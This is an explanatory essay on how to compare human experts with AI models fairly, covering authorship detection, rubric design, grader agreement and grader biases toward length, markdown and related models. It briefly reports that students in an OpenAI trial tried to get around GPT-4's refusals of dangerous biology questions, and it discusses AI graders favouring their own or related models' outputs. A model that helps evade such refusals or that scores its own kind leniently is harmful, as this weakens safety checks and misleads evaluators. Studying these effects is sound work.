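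Automated graders are now much better than people at telling who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of AI texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models noticed small habits, such as Claude putting spaces around dashes and GPT leaving out the comma before "and" in a list.

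This ability is recent. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written the prose 55% of the time, so an automated grader from that year could barely tell them apart, even when nobody had hidden the source. A grader built on a model from late 2026 probably can, and polishing the human answers wouldn't change that. When a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or edited the text, Claude Fable 5.2 still recognised the ideas as human 99% of the time.

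Models can sometimes even name the expert. In a study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. The model relied on memory, so this works best for people who have published a lot, as many expert panelists have. However, the researchers asked the models to identify the author, and the texts averaged about 750 words. A grader that sees a 50-word answer has fewer clues, and it may not use them if it isn't asked who wrote the answer.

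### Whether knowing the author changes the score

A grader who guesses the author may still score the answer fairly. The four reviewers in Liu and colleagues' study gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51, although they recognised about three quarters of them. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, people who could tell the sources apart did not rate the answers differently from people who couldn't.

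This evidence is reassuring but indirect. The averages would also be equal if the AI plans were slightly better and graders marked them down slightly. A grader's guess about the author can also result from the rating, because someone who admires an answer may conclude that an expert wrote it, as many of the software experts did. Asking graders to guess the author therefore shows whether the blinding failed, but not how much the failure changed the scores.

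An experiment that assigns labels at random avoids this problem, because the label can't depend on what the reader thinks of the text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments that contained faulty arguments and were labelled as the work of a human, an AI or a combination of the two. Trust and overall evaluation were both about 0.76 rating points higher with the human label than with the AI label. Comments labelled as written by an AI with human help were rated about as low as those labelled as written by an AI alone. Comments labelled as written by a human with AI help were rated clearly higher than those with the AI label, and not reliably lower than those with the human label. According to the paper's subtitle, labels swayed people more than they swayed language models.

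The participants were not specialists grading technical answers, and being told who wrote a text has a stronger effect than merely suspecting it. Research on essays suggests that expectations matter most when a text is hard to judge. A report by the testing organisation ACT describes an experiment in which some markers expected good work and others poor work. Those who expected good work gave more generous marks, but the difference was smaller when the handwriting was easy to read. By the same logic, a specialist who can see at once whether an answer is right should be less influenced by who seems to have written it.

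The two effects of a typo can be put into one formula:

Change in score = −d + (q₁ − q₀) × b

Here d is the direct penalty for the typo, q₀ and q₁ are the grader's estimates of the probability that a person wrote the answer, before and after noticing the typo, and b is the bonus that the grader gives to human work. Suppose that a typo directly lowers the score by 0.2 points and raises the grader's belief in a human author from 50% to 80% (both figures are invented), and that b is the 0.76 points from the label experiment. The change is −0.2 + 0.3 × 0.76, or about +0.03, so the typo doesn't lower the expert's score. If the grader prefers AI work, b is negative, and the typo lowers the score both directly and by strengthening the grader's belief that a person wrote the answer.

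Correcting typos may not help the experts as much as the essay research suggests. It removes the penalty for typos, but if graders favour people, it may also remove some of the bonus the experts get for looking human.

### Errors of substance

Some one-letter mistakes change the meaning of an instruction. "Giev 5 mg" is a harmless typo because everyone can see what it means, but leaving the "m" out of "Give 5 mg" makes the dose 1,000 times too large, and a spellchecker would not flag it. A missing "not" or a misplaced decimal point can be just as serious.

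The criteria Witchel and colleagues used to choose harmless typos for their experiment also work well as a definition. The word had to be obviously misspelled, its meaning had to remain clear, and the error could not turn it into another word that sounds the same. A mistake that fails any of these tests may be an error of substance, so someone who knows the subject should look at it before anyone corrects it.

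This matters because a language model asked to fix typos may also correct a wrong dose. The expert would then get credit for an answer they never gave, and the human baseline would be too high. The model could also introduce an error and make the baseline too low. The same rule has to apply to the AI's answers, where a wrong unit can be easy to miss in otherwise perfect prose.

Win rates don't distinguish between the two sorts of error, since a loss caused by an ugly slide counts as much as one caused by a dangerous mistake. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts review the work on which GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. The experts rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning it would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, as a wrong diagnosis would be.

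A grader often can't tell whether an expert who wrote "5 g" had the wrong dose in mind or mistyped. There is a case for forgiving a possible typo in a test of what experts know, but the error has to count in a test of whether someone could safely follow the answer, because the reader would give the wrong dose either way.

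## What a difference in detail and completeness does

Experts usually make fewer points in a written answer than models do. If a rubric gives credit for each point, everything an expert leaves out adds to the model's lead, whether or not the expert knew it.

For *WHBench*, a test with 47 questions about women's health, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) collected four to six answers to each question from clinicians who couldn't see one another's work. These answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. The rubric has 23 criteria, so a 94-word answer has about four words for each. An automated grader starts every criterion as failed and passes it only if the response clearly and explicitly meets it. Maurya and colleagues scored only the models and used the clinicians' answers as references. The clinicians' answers would probably have failed many criteria under the same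 rubric simply because they were so short.

### Why experts leave things out

Experts assume that the reader shares much of their knowledge. A biologist who writes for other biologists doesn't tell them to label their tubes. The habit is hard to drop even when the reader is a beginner. In *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts who explained an electronic wiring task to novices used more abstract and advanced statements than beginners did, and fewer concrete ones.

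Experts also tend to answer only the question they were asked, while models often add context that nobody requested and can gain points for it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give the example of a question that asks for the name of the UK prime minister. If the grading guidance also mentions when the prime minister was elected, an automated grader may mark down an answer that gives only the name. They recommend that the question ask for everything the guidance requires. If an answer must mention two of five items, for example, the question should ask for two.

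Finally, experts often stop once they have made the decisive point. Medical educators have long worried about this in OSCEs, practical exams in which examiners tick off what a doctor does. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) titled their paper *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. But later research found that at most exam stations, checklists reflect a doctor's level of training about as well as overall ratings do.

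Some omissions are faults even when an expert makes them. In *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, the most experienced doctors scored lower on checklists for putting a breathing tube into a newborn, but did well when raters judged the whole procedure. The study suggests that experienced doctors skip parts of the preparation, which could leave them badly prepared if the procedure turns out to be difficult.

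### Not stating something and not knowing it

When an expert's written answer lacks a point, a grader can't tell whether the expert didn't know it or didn't bother to write it down. The sample instructions that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give their automated grader allow synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning, but if the expert took a step for granted and left it out, the grader has no wording to match.

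In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems and 101 generalist doctors on cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients. An automated grader compared the plans with a list of possible actions, about 42 per case, that specialists had rated appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate. Omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. Wu and colleagues found that the grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it.

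For some cases, the doctors could consult GPT-5.4, but they often left appropriate recommendations it had given out of their plans. Lack of information can't fully explain these omissions, since the recommendations were in the chat. A doctor may have disagreed with a recommendation, thought it too obvious to repeat, or overlooked it, and the finished plan doesn't show which.

The doctors received nearly the same instructions as the models, so they knew that Wu and colleagues wanted complete plans. Many of the omissions concerned patient advice and follow-up. Wu and colleagues suggest that generalist doctors may not see it as their job to cover all of this in a written plan, even when the instructions ask for it.

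The way Wu and colleagues built the list may also favour models. Eight AI models proposed 17,278 actions, which a physician condensed to 4,249 with the help of AI. The specialists' ratings then determined which actions were appropriate, so the list reflects more than what models tend to write. But a doctor might get no credit for a good action that none of the models had proposed.

The scoring counts a severe error 24 times as much as a mild one, so it penalizes a doctor only slightly for leaving out a minor piece of advice.

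Researchers could ask short follow-up questions about points missing from an expert's written answer to find out whether the expert didn't know them or just didn't write them down. "Would you have done this?" is a weak test, because people easily convince themselves that they would have. A question that doesn't give away the answer, such as "What would you check before the next step?", works better, but the model has to answer it too.

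### How the scoring rule can reverse the result

In an invented example, a rubric lists ten points for a laboratory procedure. An expert states five of them, leaves out three as obvious and doesn't know the other two. A model's output contains eight, but it also includes an extra step that ruins the procedure.

| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Points stated | 5 | 8 |
| Points left out as obvious | 3 | 0 |
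| Other points missing | 2 | 2 |
| Adds a step that ruins the procedure | no | yes |
| Score if the points are added up | 50% | 80% |
| Score if any unworkable answer gets zero | 50% | 0% |

The expert knows as many of the points as the model states, but scores 30 percentage points lower when the grader counts the points in each answer, because the expert leaves out three obvious steps. If the grader instead failed any answer that wouldn't work, the expert would score higher than the model. This assumes that the expert's answer would work, since the reader would fill in the obvious steps and the two points the expert doesn't know are only refinements.

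Deducting points for the bad step may not be enough. If the deduction is two points, the model still scores 60%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can make up for such a deduction by adding more material. It proposes adding a "failure clause" to each part of the rubric, naming a condition that fails that part no matter how much else the response contains. Good work in one part can still make up for failure in another.

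*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking how much of the score a response keeps if it fails one essential requirement and meets all the others. *WHBench* does badly on this check. Maurya and colleagues say that its penalties stop a well-formatted but dangerous response from scoring well, but a response that recommends something unsafe loses only 11 points on a 150-point scale, six for safety and five as a penalty. If it passed everything else, it would score 92.7%, above the 80% threshold for "Correct".

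A dangerous response would usually also fail other criteria, so few would score that high in practice. Maurya and colleagues separately report how often each model made an unsafe recommendation or left out something needed for safety. GPT-5.4 had the third-highest overall score, 66.8%, but 47.5% of its responses had at least one of these faults.

Medical tests currently use both partial-credit and all-or-nothing scoring. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results from several tests, including HealthBench Professional, which gives partial credit, and PhysicianBench, which requires a response to pass every checkpoint in a case. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses a rule in between, giving no credit to a response that covers fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria for its case. Physicians helped set this threshold.

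Under a strict rule, the expert in the example also gets zero if the rubric treats even one of the three obvious steps as essential. The rule favours experts only if the rubric's writer distinguishes steps that any competent reader would supply from steps the reader has to be told.

Without a list of required points, omissions may barely lower the expert's score, because graders have trouble noticing what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an automated grader looked for faults in clinical texts. Given one text with a wrong statement and one without, it would pick the faulty one about 81% of the time. When the fault was an omission, the figure was 57.5%, and guessing would give 50%. An incomplete expert answer could therefore score well in an overall judgement but poorly under a rubric.

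### The petunia task

The UK's AI Security Institute scores the same answers both ways. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a test in which a model writes instructions for genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. They expect a good answer to such a task to exceed 3,000 tokens, or over 2,000 words, and a perfect one to take an expert several hours.

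The end-to-end score runs from 0 to 10 and estimates how likely the instructions are to succeed. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first requirement that the answer fails. An answer counts as feasible if it scores 5 or more. Below that, it lacks something fundamental and would not work.

For the second score, called partial credits, the institute lists all the requirements together and gives each a value of one to four points. An answer earns points for every requirement it meets, even if it misses an earlier one. Pencharz and colleagues added this score because the first score can hide large differences between answers. For example, two answers that lack the same critical component might both get 2 out of 10 on the first score, even though adding that component would raise one to 3 and the other to 8.

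Either score could miss the ruinous step in the invented example, because both depend mainly on whether an answer includes the required content. Pencharz and colleagues also say their automated grader can't check facts.

The grader marked each answer ten times and reported the median. It judged 86% of the answers from o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model. Human experts then checked a small sample of the answers it had judged feasible and downgraded more than 70% of them. The institute usually has two experts check five such answers per task, so this percentage may rest on only a few answers. Pencharz and colleagues don't say how many of the downgraded answers fell below 5.

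A common reason for the lower grades was that answers mentioned only a generic type of vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric requires an answer to name the vector, but the automated grader tended to accept a generic type. The experts followed the rubric closely instead of using their own discretion, so their grades don't show whether they thought the instructions would fail.

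How much an answer loses by leaving out the name depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose level 5 requires the name and the partial-credit list totals 40 points (both invented). An answer that is perfect except for the name would score 4 out of 10 and count as unworkable, but its partial-credit score would be at least 90%.

Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success more likely, and how much detail it is reasonable to expect from a human expert given such a general task description. They can't answer the second question from their data because the test had no human baseline. A biologist might leave out the name because the choice depends on what the lab has in its freezer. If most experts left it out, requiring it would penalize competent people for normal writing habits. If nearly all of them gave the name unprompted, it would be fair to expect it from a model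 too.

Pencharz and colleagues suggest either dropping the requirement or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. The reasoning of Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen implies that the task should also ask for the vector's name. That would be fairer to experts, but it would tell the model part of what a user needs to know, and the institute wants to test whether the model can work that out.

### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

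Differences in what people write down can also affect comparisons between people with and without a model. In the 2024 trial in which OpenAI gave half of its biologists and students access to GPT-4, accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including the tacit information needed to carry them out. On average, access to GPT-4 raised the scores by these amounts on the ten-point scales:

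| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Students | +0.25 | +0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. Access to GPT-4 also didn't save time or make the tasks seem easier, and scores for innovation were low in every group.

The completeness scale gives higher scores for writing down information that experts often leave unsaid. OpenAI acknowledged that the participants with GPT-4 may have written down more without knowing more. In the 20 to 30 minutes each task took, someone with GPT-4 could probably copy a ready-made list, while someone without it had to write out every detail.

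OpenAI raises this possibility only about completeness, but it could apply to accuracy too. Under the trial's rule about missed early steps, an expert who left out the first step because it was obvious could lose credit for later steps they described correctly.

The experts gained more than the students on both scales, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote out things that experts know but rarely mention. But the two groups also used different versions of GPT-4, which could explain the gap. The experts had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions and, in one example, listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI also warns against comparing the two groups, because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

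### Who will use the answer

The details an expert leaves out may be the ones a novice needs most. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, an article on research into teaching, explains that the same information can be essential for a novice and redundant for someone who knows more. In the ten-point example, a beginner might not be able to fill in the three obvious steps the expert left out, in which case the expert's answer would fail too. If a supervisor could spot the model's one bad step, the model's answer might be more useful than the expert's.

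Specialists can also want more detail than other specialists give them. *OpenScholar* (2024) tested a system of the same name that finds and summarises scientific papers. Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions about the research literature, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. Sixteen specialists then compared these answers with those from three AI systems. The table gives each system's lead over the human answers on five-point scales, and how often the specialists preferred the system's answer or the human one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

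| System | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance | Preferred the AI | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 31.9% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar with a small model | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 70.0% | 23.2% |

The specialists preferred OpenScholar with the small model more often than the human answers, even though they found it less relevant and less well organised. They rated it higher only on coverage, which includes both depth and range of topics. GPT-4o on its own was better organised than the human answers but covered less, and it usually lost to them. Three systems are too few to prove that coverage decided the result, but the specialists also mentioned coverage most often when explaining their choices.

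OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, so the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the better system's answers to roughly human length. The specialists still preferred the AI answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full-length answers. With only 50 questions, the 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points, but the short answers clearly kept most of their appeal. They probably made more useful points than the human answers in the same space. In their comments, the specialists often asked for more detail in both the short AI answers and the human ones.

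Human experts can cover only so much in an answer of normal length. In *ResearchQA* (2025), a test of scholarly questions in 75 fields, longer answers covered a larger share of rubric items, up to about 2,000 words. Expert answers on similar topics average 289 words. Researchers who score coverage should therefore tell experts how much to write and pay them for the time it takes.

The rubric should also name the intended reader. It makes sense to require the obvious steps if the reader is a beginner who will work alone, and the experts need to know that before they write. A shorter list may be enough for a specialist. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical exams in which a checklist limited to items that distinguish one diagnosis from another gave more generalisable scores than one that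 covered everything.

Even a complete answer may not help the person who receives it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen treat this as a separate question, to be answered by testing whether people do better at the real task. *IatroBench* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used language models did no better than a control group, although the models alone correctly identified the medical condition 94.9% of the time.

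## How human and automated graders treat expert answers

Experts often disagree about which of two answers is better. In GDPval, two professionals who graded the same pair agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with a human grader 66% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the professional as 0. They define agreement as:

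Agreement = average of 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

Two graders get no credit for agreement if they name different winners, and half credit if only one of them calls a tie. Graders who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so 71% agreement is only 21 percentage points better than chance.

### What disagreement does to a win rate

A rough model shows how much this matters. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, that nobody calls a tie, and that each expert independently picks the wrong answer with probability e. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

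(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71

This gives e ≈ 0.18, so each expert is right about 82% of the time. The reported win rate is then e + (1 − 2e) × the true win rate:

| Share of tasks on which the model is really better | Reported win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 100% | 82% |

Disagreement between graders pulls win rates towards 50%, so models that are much worse or much better than the experts look closer to them than they are. Results near 50%, like those of the best models in GDPval in 2025, hardly change. For weak models the effect is probably smaller than in the table, because GDPval's graders agreed more often about them. A majority vote of three graders would reduce the effect, since it would be right about 92% of the time under the same assumptions.

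In this model, the small gap between the automated grader's 66% agreement and the experts' 71% implies that the grader is wrong about 25% of the time, over 40% more often than an expert. An automated grader could also score above 71%, because one that was always right would agree with a single expert 82% of the time.

All of this assumes there is a right answer. GDPval's graders weigh layout and style as well as correctness, so two experts may disagree because they care about different things. In that case neither is wrong, and the win rate is only the share of expert judgements that favour the model.

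### Krippendorff's alpha

Percentage agreement also depends on how many of the answers are good. If two graders each mark a random 90% of answers as correct, they will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the graders agree perfectly, 0 means they agree no more than they would if their grades were shuffled, and a negative alpha means they agree less than that. For ordered grades, alpha can count a disagreement between "correct" and "partially correct" as smaller than one between "correct" and "incorrect".

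At the UK's AI Security Institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically get an alpha of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets. GDPval's 71% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.42 if wins and losses were evenly split with no ties (1 − 0.29/0.50). Patwardhan and colleagues don't report alpha, which they consider less suitable for their scores.

The institute's graders have an easier task than GDPval's. They check an answer of a few hundred words against written guidance on what a correct answer contains, while GDPval's graders compare whole documents, slide decks and spreadsheets with each other. Much of the difference in agreement probably comes from the tasks rather than the quality of the graders.

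### Reliability and bias

Agreement measures a grader's reliability, meaning how often it gives the grade an expert would give. A grader with high reliability can still have a large bias, meaning its errors favour either the experts or the models, and this affects the comparison between them.

In this invented example, experts and a model each write 200 answers, and expert graders judge 60% of the answers on each side to be correct. Two automated graders then mark the same answers:

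| | Expert answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A:** correct answers it fails | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong answers it passes | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement with expert graders | 85% | 85% |
| Score it reports | 60% | 60% |
| **Grader B:** correct answers it fails | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong answers it passes | 2 | 28 |
| Agreement with expert graders | 85% | 85% |
| Score it reports | 47% | 73% |

Both graders agree with the experts 85% of the time, but Grader B puts the model 26 points ahead when the two sides are equally good. The false part of the measured gap is:

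False gap = (model answers wrongly passed − wrongly failed) − (expert answers wrongly passed − wrongly failed)

with each count as a percentage of that side's answers. For Grader B this is (14 − 1) − (1 − 14) = 26 points. At 85% agreement on each side, the false gap can be as large as 30 points.

Grader B's pattern could easily arise in practice. A grader that takes fluent, complete-looking text as a sign that an answer is correct would pass some of the model's wrong answers and fail expert answers that were correct but brief.

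Grading errors that favor neither side also shrink real differences in accuracy. If a grader marks 15% of correct answers as wrong and 15% of wrong answers as correct, whoever wrote them, a real gap of 20 points between the experts and the model shrinks to 14. These errors don't create a gap when the two are equally accurate.

### How the AI Security Institute checks its graders

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check for both problems. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers in each evaluation. The institute measures reliability with alpha. To measure bias, it compares the shares of answers that the experts and the automated grader mark correct, and looks for differences between human answers and those of various models.

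A new check is necessary because a grader that works well on a weak model's answers may not work on a stronger model's. The institute also tests the grader on answers that weren't used to tune its instructions. Better instructions and worked examples improved the institute's graders most. Grading each answer several times and taking the most common grade helped less, and going beyond ten repeats added little.

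In its sample instructions, the institute tells the grader that a scientist wrote the answer, regardless of who did. It also tells the grader that the guidance is exhaustive and that they must not use outside information. These instructions limit how much a general impression of the writing can affect the grade, although recent models can often recognise AI text without being told.

In a post written before February 2025, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen said they had not yet found automated graders favouring their own outputs. Even a grader without that bias could mark human answers more harshly than model answers.

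Fifty answers are also too few to detect a moderate bias. If the grader and the experts disagree on 15% of answers, the difference between their pass rates has a margin of error of about ±11 points. Comparing that difference between 50 human answers and 50 model answers raises the margin to about ±15 points. Reducing it to ±3 points would take about 1,300 expert-graded answers of each kind. The institute can pool results across evaluations, but a check of one model on one evaluation would detect only a severe bias.

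The direction of a grader's errors matters, as in the institute's petunia task, where the automated grader was much more lenient than the experts. It graded only models' answers, so nobody knows whether it would have been as lenient with people's.

### Whether models favour text by models

A 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models favour their own writing. Patwardhan and colleagues cite it to explain why their automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed less well with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. Such work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, and the human graders also agreed less about it. But the automated grader came closer to the human level of agreement on other companies' models, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result. The lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader favoured the models' work or the professionals'.

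*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2025) also cites evidence from the 2023 paper *G-Eval* that models may prefer machine-written text to human text in general. This bias matters most when comparing models with experts, because using a grader from a different company wouldn't remove it.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much automated graders favour related models. People compared 2,205 pairs of model-written answers in seven languages, choosing the better answer or calling a tie on five criteria. Twelve models, most from 2024 and 2025, then graded the same pairs. For each model grader, the researchers calculated how much more often it preferred a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated graders. This removes any advantage that all automated graders give that related model.

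In nine of 12 combinations, the grader favoured the related model by 5 to 11 percentage points. The exceptions follow no simple rule. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down GPT-4's by 7 points, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly marked down its own.

The bias averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for how natural the answer sounded, but only 1.7 for safety. Mikhailov and colleagues also cite research that found stronger self-preference on subjective criteria, such as tone, than on verifiable ones, such as whether the answer followed instructions.

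This could explain why Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no self-preference. Their graders check an answer against a list of what it must contain, while a grader choosing the better of two answers relies more on its own preferences. If so, the risk of bias against expert answers is greatest in open-ended comparisons such as GDPval and smaller when graders have detailed guidance. The evidence is indirect, because the institute's small samples could also have hidden a bias, and all the answers in *PRIMEAPE* came from models. A direct test would have the same graders judge the same human and model answers twice, once with detailed guidance and once when asked only which answer is better.

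### Length and layout

Mikhailov and colleagues also compared how often people and automated graders preferred the longer answer. Averaged over languages and criteria, automated graders preferred it 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For overall quality, the two rates were almost the same when the answers differed in length by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, automated graders chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. This larger gap is more relevant to comparisons with experts, because models' answers are often more than twice as long as experts'.

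The automated graders called far fewer ties than people did. When people saw a tie but the grader picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Suppose an expert and a model are equally good on 40 of 100 questions, the model always writes more, and the grader picks a winner on 30 of those 40. At this rate, the model would win about 21 of those 30 and the expert about nine. Asking the grader to call ties more readily might therefore help experts more than asking it to ignore length.

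These figures don't separate padding from useful content. Only one person judged each pair before a colleague reviewed the judgement, and some "ties" might have been small differences that the first person missed.

Using several automated graders doesn't solve the problem, because they make many of the same mistakes. In 8.9% of judgements, the five best graders all gave the same verdict and the human grader disagreed. A majority vote of the five was no better than the best one alone. The graders' explanations are also a poor check, because human readers found that 87% of the explanations for wrong verdicts were consistent with those verdicts.

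Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, many of them from forums where people wrote the answers. They tested three models on a sample, and each agreed with the human choice 68% to 69% of the time. The next table shows what happened when they disagreed:

| Grader | Chose the longer answer | Chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
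| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 59% of its disagreements with people. This is weaker evidence of a bias toward longer answers than it looks, because a grader can disagree with people by choosing the longer answer only when people preferred the shorter one. If people preferred the shorter answer in 59% of all pairs, an unbiased grader would produce the same split.

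Jahan and colleagues also made small changes to the answers, such as swapping or dropping letters. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 11%, compared with under 3% when they replaced words with synonyms. They had chosen the changes to fool another model, so ordinary typos would probably lower accuracy less.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested length more directly, with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but deserved the same grade. Three of the five graders he tested also appear in *PRIMEAPE*:

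| Grader | Soumik: chose longer minus chose shorter | Mikhailov and colleagues: preference for longer, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | +2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | +6.6 points |

The columns use different scales, but the order of the graders also changes between them. Gemini favored longer answers much more than Claude did in one test and less in the other. How much a grader favors length therefore depends on the answers and the question it is asked, so researchers can't assume that a result from another study applies to their own.

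Layout affected most of the automated graders more than length did. Soumik gave them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five automated graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the people at 53%. Chatbots often use markdown by default, but experts typing into a plain text box usually don't.

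### RAND's tests of accuracy and cost

RAND, a US policy research organisation, has tested whether automated graders can replace human graders. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found early signs that an automated grader could match experts on laboratory questions, but called for a more rigorous study.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared automated grades with expert grades on four sets of work: school essays, answers about biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. They measured the gap between each pair of grades as a share of the grading scale.

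The simplest method, giving the model the experts' rubric, the question and the answer in a single prompt, usually worked best. More elaborate methods, such as having a model rewrite the rubric or split it into smaller criteria, often did worse. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was about 10% of the scale with the original rubric and 44% with a rewritten one.

Dev and colleagues also paid three non-experts to grade 47 essays and three others to grade 48 biology answers:

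| | Average error, non-experts | Average error, GPT-4.1 | Cost per non-expert | Cost of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 15.9% | 13.4% | $300 | $0.19 |
| Biology answers | 18.7% | 12.0% | $240 | $0.16 |

After allowing for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was statistically reliable for the essays but not for the biology answers. The non-experts took four to five hours, while GPT-4.1 took 10 to 16 seconds. The non-experts earned $60 an hour, but even graders hired through a crowdsourcing platform at roughly $16 an hour would cost at least 400 times as much as GPT-4.1.

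These savings don't include the cost of paying experts to supply the correct grades. Researchers need those grades to check whether the automated grader works, and they need new ones for a new kind of task. The human graders in the cost comparison were administrative and research assistants, so the results show that GPT-4.1 can replace non-experts, but not that it can replace the specialists GDPval employs.

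The tests measure graders' reliability but not whether they favour models over people, because no set contains work from both. Students wrote all the essays, and models produced everything in the other three sets. A grader could do well on all four and still favour models over experts when both answer the same question.

### Estimating each grader's taste for length

Dubois and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates a grader's biases and the quality of the answers together. They use it to show why alpha can mislead. In one simulated example, alpha was below zero because human graders consistently gave higher grades than the automated grader, and it rose substantially when the researchers removed that constant difference. A grader that is equally strict with everyone can therefore produce a low alpha without changing the gap between experts and models.

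Their model detects bias by giving each combination of grader and answerer its own term. They apply this to graders that favour one language model over another, but an expert could replace one of the models. Grader B in the earlier example would then have a negative term for expert answers and a positive one for model answers, and the analysis would also give the uncertainty of both estimates.

For paired comparisons, they add a term for length. In simplified form:

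Log-odds of choosing the first answer = c + q + g + s × d

The log-odds are zero when both answers are equally likely to win, and positive when the first is more likely to. Here c is a constant, q is the general preference for one answerer over the other, g is the grader's overall tendency to choose the first-listed answerer, and d is how much longer the first answer is. Each grader has its own preference for length, s. If a grader has made only a few comparisons, the model pulls that grader's s towards the average for all graders.

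Suppose that two answers are equally good but one is 150 words longer, and that s is 0.2 per 100 words for experts and 0.5 for an automated grader (both values are invented). The experts would choose the longer answer 57% of the time, and the automated grader would choose it 68% of the time.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so the experts' s is a useful reference point. If the automated grader has a higher s on the same pairs, it favors longer answers more than the experts do. But the comparison won't show whether the experts also favor padding.

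Dubois and colleagues used only simulated data, so their results illustrate the method but don't show how real graders behave. The method also needs pairs with varied differences in length. If every expert writes about 50 words and the model always writes about 200, s × d is nearly the same for every pair, and the analysis can't separate a preference for the model from a preference for 150 extra words. Researchers could fix this by adding some long expert answers and some short model answers. Pairs of model answers with different lengths would also help, if the grader treats length the same way when a person wrote one of the answers.

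## Ways to correct for style, and what each one measures

Researchers can correct for style in advance by giving experts and models the same instructions. Afterwards, they can rewrite the answers, compare only answers of similar length, or adjust the scores. Each correction changes what the score measures, so two careful studies of the same answers could disagree about whether the model beat the experts.

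### Giving both sides the same instructions

The simplest correction is to tell experts and models how long their answers should be, who will read them and which headings to use. This only works if the experts haven't written their answers yet. OpenAI reused old expert answers for the o1 comparison, so it had to format them afterwards.

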